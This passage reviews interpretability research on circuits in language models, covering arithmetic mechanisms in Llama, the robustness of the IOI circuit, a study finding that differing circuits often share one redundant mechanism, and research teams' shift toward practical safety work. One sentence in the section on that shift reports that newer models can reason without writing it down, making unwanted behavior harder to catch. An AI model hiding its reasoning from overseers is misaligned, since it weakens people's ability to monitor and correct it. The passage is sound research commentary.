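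Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. Llama then output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never output a month. This test distinguishes the two mechanisms because 3 and 15 both correspond to March but led to different numbers. Llama uses angles for the sum, as the small network did, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of 12.

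The evidence on varied inputs is mixed for indirect object identification (IOI). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. It also cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families.

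Makou and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that different circuits mean different mechanisms. Their main task is to copy a token from an earlier sequence. For example, if "A B C D" appears and "A B C" appears later, the model should output "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They ran an automatic search three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

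The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit usually improved performance in the other bands too. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from different bands could also replace one another in interchange interventions. The search seems to have found different parts of the same redundant mechanism. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

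The method could also detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Direct tests confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the search then found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

These results help the circuit studies because a mechanism can be more general than the circuit found for it, but they also weaken the claim that any one circuit is *the* circuit for a task. They provide little evidence about templates, since Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the form of the task the same. The failures of IOI and greater-than came from a repeated name and a reversed comparison, which change the structure of the text, and natural logic is about structural changes of this kind.

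Makou and colleagues also found that the way researchers test a circuit can make it look better than it is. Many studies choose particular connections but then keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections, which is the stricter test Hanna and colleagues had used for greater-than.

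### The retreat from complete explanations

By the end of 2025, some of the people behind these studies had changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and IOI co-author Arthur Conmy helped write, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve practical safety problems directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be a full understanding of networks, built up from interpretable components and their interactions. Over the previous year, the team shifted toward work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes unwanted behavior harder to catch, and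 because researchers need to find the causes of misbehavior they have already seen. Researchers can't choose such behavior for its simplicity, and no existing theory lists the variables involved.

Others are more optimistic about the original goal. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable after all, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this view, researchers could study networks directly and use AI agents to run many experiments, which would make a theory with many variables much easier to test. But a list of what each neuron responds to would not show whether the neurons together compute something like a projectivity signature. Researchers would still need to form a hypothesis about the algorithm and test it.
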